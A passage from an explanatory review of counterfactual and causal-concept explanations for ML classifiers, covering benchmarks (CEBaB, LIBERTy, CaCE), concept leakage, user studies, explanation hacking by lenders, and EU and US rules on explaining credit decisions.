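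The researchers made similar calculations for two groups. They compared their chosen causal equations with all the equations that fit the same graph and data, and with a model that treats the concepts as independent:

| Causal assumption | One woman made old | Young people made old | Young women given make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen equations | 12.1% | 97.2% | 41.0% |
| All equations that fit | 12.1–13.8% | 97.0–97.3% | 40.1–44.2% |
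| Independent concepts | 0% | 96.6% | 35.3% |

The last column comes from the attractiveness classifier and gives the chance that make-up changes its label from unattractive to attractive. In that causal model, make-up also affects whether a nose looks pointed and eyebrows look arched. Letting linked concepts change too altered the result by about six percentage points, compared with almost nothing for the group made old. It mattered most for the single portrait, where treating the concepts as independent would have implied that age could not change the prediction. The ranges are narrow in these cases, but Bjøru and colleagues note that they can span 0 to 100% for unusual observations, so two causal models that fit the data equally well could give opposite explanations.

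Treating concepts as independent also makes a concept's estimated effect depend on which other concepts are listed. If "young" is the only concept, changing it alters the hair, the wrinkles and everything else, and the whole effect is attributed to age. If the list also includes grey hair and glasses, holding them fixed removes their share of the effect. If it includes every visible sign of age, holding them all fixed leaves age with no effect. The total effect, which lets linked concepts change with age, is the same for all three lists.

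To check whether the classifier relies on hair colour itself, a developer still needs a test that changes only the hair. Making only the hair grey changed the label from young to old for 58.0% of the men and 18.1% of the women. Adding only glasses changed it for 0.2% of people.

The framework explains the original classifier, but its answers depend on the quality of the other two models. A language model helped choose the directions of the arrows in the causal graph, and the arrow from gender to smiling is questionable. The generator receives the whole original portrait as its fixed background, although the theory requires that background to be independent of the concepts. It also treats age as either young or old, so when it is meant to change only a middle-aged person's glasses, it can also make the person slightly younger, and the change in age may be what changes the label. The portraits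 with grey hair were of lower quality than the others, probably because CelebA has few grey-haired people, and the researchers acknowledge that the lower quality may have contributed to the effect of hair colour.

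## Testing concept counterfactuals

"If the review had praised the service, the model would have classified it as positive" is a claim about service. Running the model on a rewritten review confirms only that this one text gets the new output. The rewritten review may still describe the service as bad, or it may also describe the food more favorably. A developer who wants to rely on the claim has to check that the intended concept changed, that nothing else did, that the resulting combination of concepts could occur, and that the change in output matches the concept's true effect on the model.

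### Did the intended concept change?

People can check an edit by labelling the concept in the edited input, and the edit fails if most of them still see the old value. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) did this for restaurant reviews in *CEBaB*, which they describe as the first benchmark to compare explanation methods using counterfactual texts written by people. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 reviews from OpenTable, changing one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise). The goal of an edit might be to make the food bad or to leave it out. The originals and edits totalled 15,089 texts, and five people labelled each aspect of each text as positive, negative or unknown. For 99% of the edits, at least three of the five gave the label that the editor was aiming for.

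For images, researchers usually use a classifier to assign the labels. Oueslati and colleagues tested C-VCE, their diffusion method with a built-in concept bottleneck, on CelebA portraits against L-DVCE, a version of DVCE that edits compressed images. An external classifier detected the target attribute in 97.9% of C-VCE's edits and 99.8% of L-DVCE's. Oueslati and colleagues write in their abstract that C-VCE matches or improves flip rates, but its rate was lower at the settings chosen for this comparison.

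An edit can change a classifier's prediction without looking right to people. The L-DVCE baseline follows a classifier's gradient, so some of its successes may be partly adversarial, and the smiling faces it produced often had glowing teeth and plastic-looking skin. Asking a few people whether they see a smile would show how much of its lead comes from smiles that people can recognize.

### Did anything else change?

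CEBaB uses the labels for the three aspects not being edited as a check. Two texts count as an edit pair only if they come from the same original and differ in the label of a single aspect.

An edit can change a review's tone or length without changing any of the four labels. The researchers measured how much of each review the editors had changed, on a scale where 0 means the texts are identical. The values clustered around 0.28 and 0.77, so many edits replaced most of the wording.

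For images, the usual measure is the average pixel error between the original and the edit. C-VCE's error was 31% lower than the baseline's (0.0156 against 0.0227). Under L2 distance, which gives large changes more weight, the gap narrows to 9% (0.0389 against 0.0428). C-VCE seems to change fewer pixels but to change some of them strongly, as expected of a method that copies the original outside a mask. The baseline scored slightly higher on preserving the person's identity, as measured with a face-recognition network (95.1% against 94.5%).

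Pixel error measures how much a picture changed, but not what changed. Slightly reddening the cheeks barely increases it, yet the redness may be why a smile classifier's output changes. It is more informative to run detectors for other concepts on the picture before and after the edit.

A developer can also test the generator by giving it the concept values the person already has, so that it should change nothing. If the classifier's output changes anyway, the generator is making changes that weren't requested. The generator that Bjøru and colleagues used could fail this test because it makes unintended changes to age. They judged whether it kept the concepts separate by looking at the generated images, which is a weak check for changes a person might not notice.

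Edits to an embedding need the same scrutiny. As Canizales and colleagues note, erasing one concept may also alter the strength of others. The developer can detect this by measuring the strengths again after the edit, but only for the concepts they have listed.

### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information about something other than the concept. Concept bottleneck models are prone to it if they base their final predictions on concept scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no answers. These scores can encode extra information, and training the whole model for accurate final predictions encourages the part that predicts concepts to include it.

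Suppose a bottleneck for restaurant reviews has a single concept, "good service", although the overall rating also depends on the food. The first part learns to give these scores:

| Review | Score for "good service" | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| Good service, good food | 0.95 | Positive |
| Good service, bad food | 0.65 | Negative |
| Bad service | 0.10 | Negative |

The second part outputs "positive" for any score of at least 0.8. For a reviewer who liked the waiter and hated the meal, a counterfactual search raises the score from 0.65 to 0.8 and reports that better service would have made the review positive. The reported concept is wrong, even though the search ran correctly. The reviewer had already praised the service, and rewriting the review with warmer praise for the waiter would leave the score near 0.65, while praising the food would raise it to 0.95.

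To detect leakage, a developer can retrain the second part on labels given by people instead of the scores, and compare the accuracy. In this example, both kinds of review with good service get a 1, so the second part can no longer separate them and its accuracy falls. The lost accuracy came from information that the concept was not supposed to include.

Leakage is possible in C-VCE too. After a user sets "smiling" to 1, the network combines the new concept values with its own summary of the portrait, and other details of the image bypass the bottleneck. Oueslati and colleagues describe the concept embeddings as rich in information about the image and hope to extract finer concepts from them, but this information also makes it harder to establish that changing one concept value changes only that concept.

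Bjøru and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that the named concepts are independent of everything else in the picture. But each of their causal models used only some of CelebA's labels, and the assumption fails if any unused attribute tends to occur with a named concept.

### Could the resulting combination occur?

An edit may change exactly one concept and still produce an unrealistic face. Oueslati and colleagues ran a face detector on the edited portraits to count the ones that no longer looked like faces. It found no face in 2.44% of C-VCE's images and 3.84% of the baseline's. Their realism scores were close, with an sFID of 11.42 for C-VCE and 11.65 for the baseline. When the researchers pushed the baseline towards a perfect flip rate, its sFID worsened to above 24.

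Another test added beards to women's faces, a combination that is very rare in CelebA. The baseline flipped the beard classifier's prediction for 75% of the images, and C-VCE flipped it for 1.3%. The baseline's images showed facial hair that looked pasted on. C-VCE's images showed no beard, although the faces had changed about as much as in an ordinary edit (pixel error 0.0182).

Oueslati and colleagues present the low rate mainly as a strength, because C-VCE avoids edits that contradict its training data. They suggest that this would be valuable in medical imaging, where a scan with impossible anatomy could mislead a doctor.

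They also say that the result reflects the statistical bias of the training data, which supports a less favourable reading. Some women have facial hair, even if few of them appear in a collection of celebrity portraits. A developer who wants to know whether a gender classifier relies on beards needs a picture of a bearded woman, because in ordinary portraits beards appear with other signs of a male face. C-VCE can't supply that picture. Worse, a developer who sees that the classifier's answer didn't change might conclude that beards don't matter, even though no beard appeared.

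The second reading is stronger for someone diagnosing a classifier. A combination that is rare in CelebA is still possible, and the question about beards is legitimate. But a hospital that wants typical scans may reasonably prefer a generator that avoids rare combinations.

Forcing the combination doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. Bjøru and colleagues used a generator that would add stubble to women's faces. Adding stubble changed the label to "attractive" for 13.9% of the young women whom a classifier had labelled unattractive. The classifier may respond to stubble that way, or the generator may have changed something else about the faces. The researchers report no figure for removing stubble from women, apparently because no women in the test group had any. The generator had few examples from which to learn what a woman with stubble looks like.

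### Does the change in output match the concept's true effect?

A realistic picture can still be misleading about how the model works. C-VCE, for example, turns a woman with make-up into a man without it. Suppose this raises a classifier's score for "male" from 0.1 to 0.9, but removing only the make-up would have raised it to 0.7. Attributing the whole change to gender hides how much the classifier relies on make-up. Training a generator to imitate its data closely can make this worse, because the generator also learns to reproduce correlations in the data, such as the one between gender and make-up.

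Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define what an explanation should match. The causal concept effect of a yes-or-no concept C on a classifier f is

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where I is an image, E is an average over images, and "do" means that someone sets the concept by intervention. The formula gives the classifier's average output with the concept switched on, minus its average output with the concept switched off, while the other concepts keep their values. Goyal and colleagues warn that this can break down when concepts exclude each other. Nobody can give a person blond hair while keeping it black, for example.

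A simpler calculation takes the images that happen to show the concept and those that don't, and subtracts one average output from the other. This observed difference goes wrong when concepts are correlated. In one of the experiments, each image contained a single bar, and a network had to learn whether it was horizontal or vertical. Of the horizontal bars, 60% were red and the rest green. Of the vertical ones, 40% were red. With 100 bars of each orientation, a network that ignored colour and always gave the right answer would produce these outputs for "horizontal":

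| | Horizontal bar | Vertical bar | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60 images, output 1 | 40 images, output 0 | 0.6 |
| Green | 40 images, output 1 | 60 images, output 0 | 0.4 |

The observed difference between red and green is 0.2 because orientation is a confounder, but repainting any bar would leave its output unchanged. Goyal and colleagues trained a real network on such data and measured an observed difference of 0.21. Repainting the test images showed that the true effect was 0.00. TCAV, which uses concept directions, scored colour at 0.76, although it had correctly scored colour at zero when the colours were balanced.

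The network can also learn to use the concept because of a correlation. When 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical ones were red, the true effect of colour was 0.58 and the observed difference was 1.00. The network relied on colour, but less than the observed difference suggested.

### Estimating the effect with a generator

Most real photographs cannot be repainted this neatly, so Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder to generate images from a latent code, a class label and a concept value. One version of their method generates two images from the same code, one with the concept on and one with it off. The other starts from a real image and regenerates it with the concept reversed, much as a counterfactual explanation does.

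| Data | True effect | Both images generated | Actual image edited | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% red | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% red | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% red | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Bathrooms and showers, 99% and 1% with a pasted object | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

Editing actual images badly underestimated the effect in the strongly biased datasets. A developer who relied on the edits in the third row would have concluded that colour hardly mattered.

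The researchers could produce the table only because they controlled how the images were made. They had no such control over CelebA, so they used a second generator, StarGAN, as an approximate reference for the effect of blond hair on a gender classifier. The estimates from editing actual images were within about 0.01 of StarGAN's at every level of bias. This agreement is encouraging, but the two generators were trained on the same portraits and could share the same errors.

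Goyal and colleagues suggest two further checks for when the true effect is unknown. The first is to treat the class label itself as the concept, which should have a large effect on a competent classifier. On a dataset of coloured digits, the measured effect was 0.152 out of a maximum of about 0.2. The second is to add a meaningless random concept, which should have no effect, and the measured effect was 0.003. If a generator fails either check, its estimates are probably wrong, though passing both doesn't show that they are right.

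### Human edits as the reference

CEBaB provides reference values for testing explanations of text models. For each pair of texts that differ by an edit to a concept, the individual effect of that concept is the model's output on one text minus its output on the other. An explanation method has to predict this difference without seeing the edited text.

The true effect on the model can differ from the effect on people. Abraham and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to predict star ratings from the reviews. The table shows the average change when an edit turned an aspect from negative to positive:

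| Aspect | Change in the model's rating | Change in people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The researchers consider these columns well aligned, and the order is the same in both. But the model's response to service was 45% larger than people's. An explanation that put the effect of service at one star, which is accurate for diners, would be wrong about the model.

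They scored each prediction with three distances. Cosine distance compares only the direction of the change, another measure compares only its size, and L2 distance reflects both. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.3 and raises that of "negative" by 0.3:

| Predicted change (positive, negative) | Cosine | Size only | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2, +0.2 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| +0.3, −0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0.85 |

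The second prediction gets the size exactly right and the direction exactly wrong, so no single distance is enough.

Most of the published methods, including TCAV, performed worse than a simple baseline. The baseline predicts a review's four aspect labels, finds another real review whose labels differ only in the changed aspect, and subtracts the model's output for one review from its output for the other. Only a method that removes concepts from the model's internal representation matched the baseline on the direction of the estimated effect.

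The comparison was uneven, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. The baseline was given the aspect's new value and predicted labels for the other aspects, whereas TCAV had neither. The result therefore shows how useful that information is, as well as how weak the methods were. It also comes from one kind of text and four concepts with only simple relationships.

### LIBERTy

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, a benchmark released in January 2026, replaced the human editors with a structural causal model. They wrote equations for how the concepts influence one another and made a language model, GPT-4o, the final equation, which turns the concept values into a text. To make a counterfactual, they proceed as follows:

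1. Keep the random factors behind the original text, including an invented author and a template for the text's structure.
2. Set one concept to a new value.
3. Recalculate every concept that depends on it.
4. Have GPT-4o write the text again from the new values, with random sampling switched off.

Across the three datasets, a model predicts the risk of workplace violence from interviews with nurses, predicts a disease from forum posts, and rates job applicants from their personal statements. Each dataset has at least eight concepts, and the texts average more than 300 words. The causal graphs draw on published studies and statistics, but the researchers don't claim that the graphs describe the real world.

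GPT-4o may change unrelated wording when it rewrites a text. These changes are still part of the concept's effect under the benchmark's definition, because GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the data. The reference effects are therefore exact for the invented world, but Toker and colleagues call them "silver" instead of "gold" because the texts are synthetic.

LIBERTy reports two scores. Error distance is the average of CEBaB's three distances, so 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness measures whether an explanation ranks two concept changes correctly. Suppose losing a degree lowers an applicant's probability of being rated "outstanding" by 0.30, and a change of age lowers it by 0.10. An explanation that scores these changes −9 and −2 on its own scale ranks them correctly for that rating. The score is the share of such comparisons ranked correctly, so 1 is perfect and random guessing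 would get about 0.5.

These are the averages over the three datasets and five explained models:

| Explanation method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels (CEBaB's baseline) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
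| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the embedding (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method still ranked about a quarter of the comparisons wrongly. It did much better on DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on the benchmark's own data (0.16 and 0.88), than on GPT-4o, which was not (0.48 and 0.70). This is probably because a network trained to predict the benchmark's labels measures similarity much as DeBERTa-v3 does, while GPT-4o may respond to other features of the text.

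The errors affect which concepts an auditor would identify as most influential. When GPT-4o rated job applicants, the three concepts with the largest true effects were work experience, education and race. The best matching method listed education, work experience and age, while rewriting listed education, work experience and socioeconomic status, so both left out race.

### Why rewriting did well on one benchmark and badly on the other

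Gat and colleagues found in 2023 that rewriting by a language model did better than matching on CEBaB, but matching did better in LIBERTy. Calderon co-wrote both papers, so the LIBERTy team had no obvious reason to make rewriting look bad.

Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how a person edits a short review, which is what CEBaB rewards. LIBERTy instead rewards predicting what the text would have been if the concept had been different from the start. CEBaB's editors also kept the other aspects of the review unchanged, while LIBERTy lets a change in the concept affect everything downstream of it. The best rewriting prompt did allow downstream concepts to change, but the language model had to predict how they would change without the equations or the person's unobserved factors.

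Matching has an advantage in this test because it draws its comparison texts from the same synthetic process that produced the reference texts. The low score for rewriting means that the explained model's output on a rewritten text often differs from its output on LIBERTy's reference text for the same change. The output on the rewritten text is not itself in doubt, since anyone can run the model and check it.

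The spread of changes also matters when the benchmark measures a model's sensitivity to a concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the model's probabilities and compare the total with the concept's effect in the causal model. They report that GPT-4o responds weakly to demographic concepts, probably because of its safety training. For job applicants, its sensitivity to gender was 0.21, compared with 0.37 in the causal model. But in the workplace-violence data, its sensitivity to race was 0.72, the highest of the five models and above the 0.48 in the causal model.

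Even the figure for gender can include a model's response to other concepts. In the applicant data, gender influences the rating only through concepts such as education and work experience, so a counterfactual that changes the applicant's gender may change her qualifications too. A model that ignored gender would still react to those changes.

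## Giving counterfactuals to people

People can learn nothing from a counterfactual that passes every test in the last section. Researchers long assumed that people would understand these explanations because they think in "if only" terms every day. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) reviewed 117 papers to see how often this had been tested. They found that 36 included a user study, but only 25 tested the method the paper proposed, and only seven compared one method with another. Many of the studies had too few participants or used unsuitable statistics.

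### Predicting the model's next decision

A common test of understanding shows people some decisions with explanations, then asks them to predict new decisions without explanations. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, gave this test to 127 volunteers, using an invented app that judges whether someone is over the drink-drive limit. The app uses the person's weight and gender, how much they drank and over how long, and whether they had eaten. After judging each practice case, participants saw the app's answer with a counterfactual (he would have been under the limit with three units instead of five), a causal explanation (he was over because he drank five units) or a bare description.

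People who had seen counterfactuals predicted new decisions better than those who had seen descriptions, but no better than those who had seen causal explanations. They still found the counterfactuals more satisfying than the causal explanations and trusted them more. Explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, were easier to understand than explanations about quantities, such as body weight, but most search methods don't account for this difference.

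Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, tested 177 people, some of whom used an app about the safety of unfamiliar chemicals. These participants also rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the app's decisions no more accurately with them. In a second experiment, participants made their own decisions about each case instead of predicting the app's, and counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did. The app was always right in both experiments, so the two questions should have had the same answers, and it is unclear why the wording mattered.

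A single counterfactual also leaves open how much further the person could go. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, compared single counterfactuals with intervals, which give a range of values for each feature. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices after seeing a model's prediction and, in three of the four groups, an explanation. The table shows how each type of explanation changed the error in people's estimates, on the paper's own scale, compared with no explanation:

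| Explanation | Change in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Importance score for each feature | −0.097 | 0.16 |
| Single counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.08 |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | Below 0.05 |

Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three types of explanation, although they conclude that intervals are clearly superior. Participants given intervals did better than those given no explanation. Single counterfactuals may have a slightly smaller effect, which the study was too small to confirm. Participants could also reduce their error by copying the model's prediction, which was on the screen. When they later had to predict the model's price without seeing it, no group did better than any other.

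### Confidence without understanding

In the last part of the same experiment, participants chose between letting the model price a house and doing it themselves. The estimated odds of choosing the model were about 54 times as high for those who had seen intervals as for those who had seen no explanation (a log-odds coefficient of 3.99), although they were no better at predicting what the model would do. The difference in choices disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house. Relying on the model was sensible here, because people's own estimates tended to be worse. The same explanations could lead people to rely on a bad model when they shouldn't.

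Other kinds of explanation have helped people predict a model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, studied a language model's ordinary, non-counterfactual explanations of its answers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and the model's answer, with or without its explanation, then predicted its answer to a changed version of the question. The explanations made people's predictions more accurate, but the gain depended strongly on how the researchers had changed the question. When language models made the predictions instead, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by about 15, because the stronger one already predicted fairly well without them. A study that tries only one kind of changed question, or one kind of reader, can therefore make an explanation look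 more or less useful than it is.

### When the closest change taught more

Much of the work on plausibility assumes that realistic counterfactuals are more useful to people. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, expected to confirm this with a game in which players fed a pack of aliens. In each of twelve rounds, a player chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grew or shrank. Growth depended on the second plant, but only if the meal also had one or two leaves of the fourth plant or at least four of the fifth. After every second round, one group saw the meals closest to their own that would have worked better. The other group saw better meals taken only from the model's training data, which counted as plausible.

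Of the 100 people recruited, 74 passed the attention checks. The closest-change group had larger packs, by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.012 and p < 0.001). The two groups rated their explanations about equally useful, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference in pack size.

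The closest-change group did better in the game, but when asked which plants mattered, they got an average of 2.85 out of 5 right, not significantly above the 2.5 expected from guessing. The plausible group averaged 3.21, which was above chance, though the difference between the groups was not significant. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that small changes were easier to relate to what a player had just done, and that newcomers couldn't benefit from plausible counterfactuals because they didn't know what aliens normally eat. Loan applicants know something about typical incomes and debts, so the result may not carry over to them.

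People's preferences do not follow the usual measures either. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a clear mismatch between measures such as proximity and the counterfactuals that users preferred. After interviewing 43 people, the researchers built a model that picked the user's preferred counterfactual 84% of the time. Sparsity measures favour changing fewer features, but Keane and colleagues cite studies in which people rated explanations that changed two or three features well above those that changed only one. A preferred explanation may not be the most instructive one, though, and none of these experiments tested whether anyone got a better decision afterwards.

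### Many true answers, one letter

The lender's linear model from the earlier sections approves anyone whose income is at least 15 plus twice their debt, both in thousands. The lender could tell the applicant that she needs an income of 39, a debt of 7.5 or any of countless combinations of the two, or it could send her the rule. A large forest or network has no such short rule, so someone has to select a few counterfactuals from thousands.

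In practice, the lender selects which counterfactuals an applicant sees when it chooses the distance function, which features to hold fixed and how many explanations to give. The lender may have its own interests. For example, one that sells debt-consolidation loans has a reason to send a counterfactual about debt.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, list what such a letter takes for granted:

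- A change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. "£9,000 more income" could mean a promotion, a second job or longer hours.
- The training data alone can show how changes in different features compare, as when a program divides each change by its MAD.
- The features matter only to this decision. An applicant who pays off debt from her pension savings may get the loan and be poorer in retirement.
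- The model stays the same, going further in the recommended direction never hurts, and the only outcomes are yes and no. Real loans also come with different interest rates.

They argue that choosing which counterfactuals to show applicants gives lenders unchecked power. Letting applicants state their preferences would reduce that power, but a lender that tried to fit its advice to an applicant's life would have to ask many more questions about it. If lenders instead sent every applicant a long list of counterfactuals, applicants would have to sort through it themselves.

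### Explanation hacking

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, describe a 65-year-old whose bank refuses him a loan mainly because of his age. He would have got the loan if he had been five to ten years younger, or if he had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 a year more. Both counterfactuals are true, but he can act only on the second, so a method designed for recourse selects it. He then works on his finances and never learns that his age was the main reason for the refusal.

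A company can search thousands of counterfactuals for the ones that suit it, and even give conflicting ones to different people. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until something looks significant. Each counterfactual is true, so checking its validity won't expose how the company selected it.

They also object that recourse shifts responsibility to the applicant. Suppose a fire spreads through a block of flats because the landlord used illegal, flammable materials. He could truthfully tell his tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had owned no books or furniture and had installed fountains along the walls. They could follow this advice, but it conceals who was at fault.

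Their remedy is to always explain the main reasons for a decision and to present advice separately, as a recommendation. They also want developers to register their search method and its assumptions in advance, and to keep to them even when the result is unwelcome. They concede they have no method for finding the main reasons. Finding them is hard because, in a model with many interacting features, which feature "weighed most" can depend on the comparison case. Registration is easier to apply because the lender only has to fix its choices before seeing the results.

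### Varied explanations and outside audits

A varied set of counterfactuals can leave less room for selection, but the diversity term in a method such as DiCE spreads the results only over features that the search may change. If the 65-year-old's bank had sent him three quite different explanations, one of them might well have mentioned age, unless the bank had frozen that feature, in which case all three would have omitted it.

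An outside auditor does not have to accept those restrictions and can look at many applicants at once. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) points out that counterfactuals can reveal discrimination when sensitive features, such as gender, keep appearing in them. But a model may also use a sensitive feature that does not appear. Race never appeared in the white law students' explanations, although the network used it.

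*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), by Slack and others, found that a dishonest developer can train a model whose counterfactuals look fair to an auditor, even though some groups can get a better decision much more easily than others. An auditor should therefore repeat the search with other algorithms and slightly altered files. The auditor should also change the sensitive feature in many files and compare the model's outputs directly. This second check doesn't depend on any search, but it requires access to the model the company actually uses.

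### What the law requires

Under European case law, a counterfactual can be an acceptable form of explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In its judgment of 27 February 2025 (C-203/22), the EU Court of Justice held that the company must explain intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The national court could accept information on how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which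 weighs the interests on both sides.

The judgment permits counterfactuals but doesn't require them, and it doesn't settle who chooses the changes they describe. A company that presents only a single change of its own choosing may not comply, because it must still explain the principles it applied.

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people can demand an explanation of some decisions that a deployer, such as a bank, bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and the article doesn't mention counterfactuals.

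The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter containing those duties but applies only to high-risk systems, so it is arguable whether applicants can already use it. A lender can safely assume that it must be ready by December 2027 at the latest.

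In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse-action notice. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can request them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. But the official interpretation lets the lender give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how long would have been enough, so these rules don't give the applicant a right to a counterfactual.

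The same interpretation forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason, so if the 65-year-old's bank were American, its letter about debt and income would be inadequate. Regulation B also bars credit-scoring systems from counting age against applicants 62 or older, so the counterfactual the bank withheld would have been evidence that its model was unlawful.

### A counterfactual contract

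*Counterfactuals Without Worlds*, a philosophical paper from ICML 2026, argues that many counterfactual explanations are under-specified rather than false. They leave out which alternatives were possible, hold fixed things that would really change, and don't account for the person and institution that have to use them. To fix this, the paper proposes a "counterfactual contract" with six fields.

The table shows it filled in with invented entries for the applicant from the causal sections, who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves her if her salary plus five times her balance is at least $225,000.

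| Field | What it settles | Entry for this refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Which outcome the explanation compares with the actual one | Refused, rather than approved at the standard interest rate |
| Modal space | Which alternatives count as possible | A different salary or balance for the same person, with the rest of her file unchanged |
| Causal commitments | What else would change | She saves 30 cents of each extra dollar, and a gift leaves her salary as it is |
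| Admissible actions | What she may do to qualify | A raise, a better-paid job, extra saving or a gift, but no borrowed deposit |
| Decision-rule stability | How long the rule will hold | The lender keeps this formula and threshold for 24 months |
| Answerability | Who owes an answer to whom, and about what | The lender's credit department must correct errors in her file and justify any refusal if she meets the terms |

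Her letter could then say that a salary of $85,000 should bring her balance to $28,000 after a year, when she would qualify, or that a gift of $5,000 would let her qualify now.

The modal-space field is hardest to fill in for social categories. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* argues that we often can't imagine changing a category such as race while keeping the rest of the person the same. A lender can still change the entry for race in an applicant's file and run the model again, as long as it presents the result as a fact about the file and doesn't claim to know how the applicant would have lived as a person of another race.

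Filling in the fields together can reveal conflicts between them. If the lender kept its rule for only 12 months, the advice about salary would be useless, because she would need time to find the job and then a year to save. The gift would still work. Karimi and colleagues point out another common assumption, that only the applicant's own actions change anything. If her rent rises, she may save less than 30 cents per dollar. The letter should distinguish the lender's promise to approve a total of $225,000 from her future balance, which is only a forecast.

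None of the user studies described above tested anything like this contract, so applicants may find it too long to use. It would still make some omissions visible. For example, a bank that searched only over debt and income would have to state in the modal-space field that it had kept the 65-year-old's age fixed. He could then ask what happens when his age is allowed to vary.
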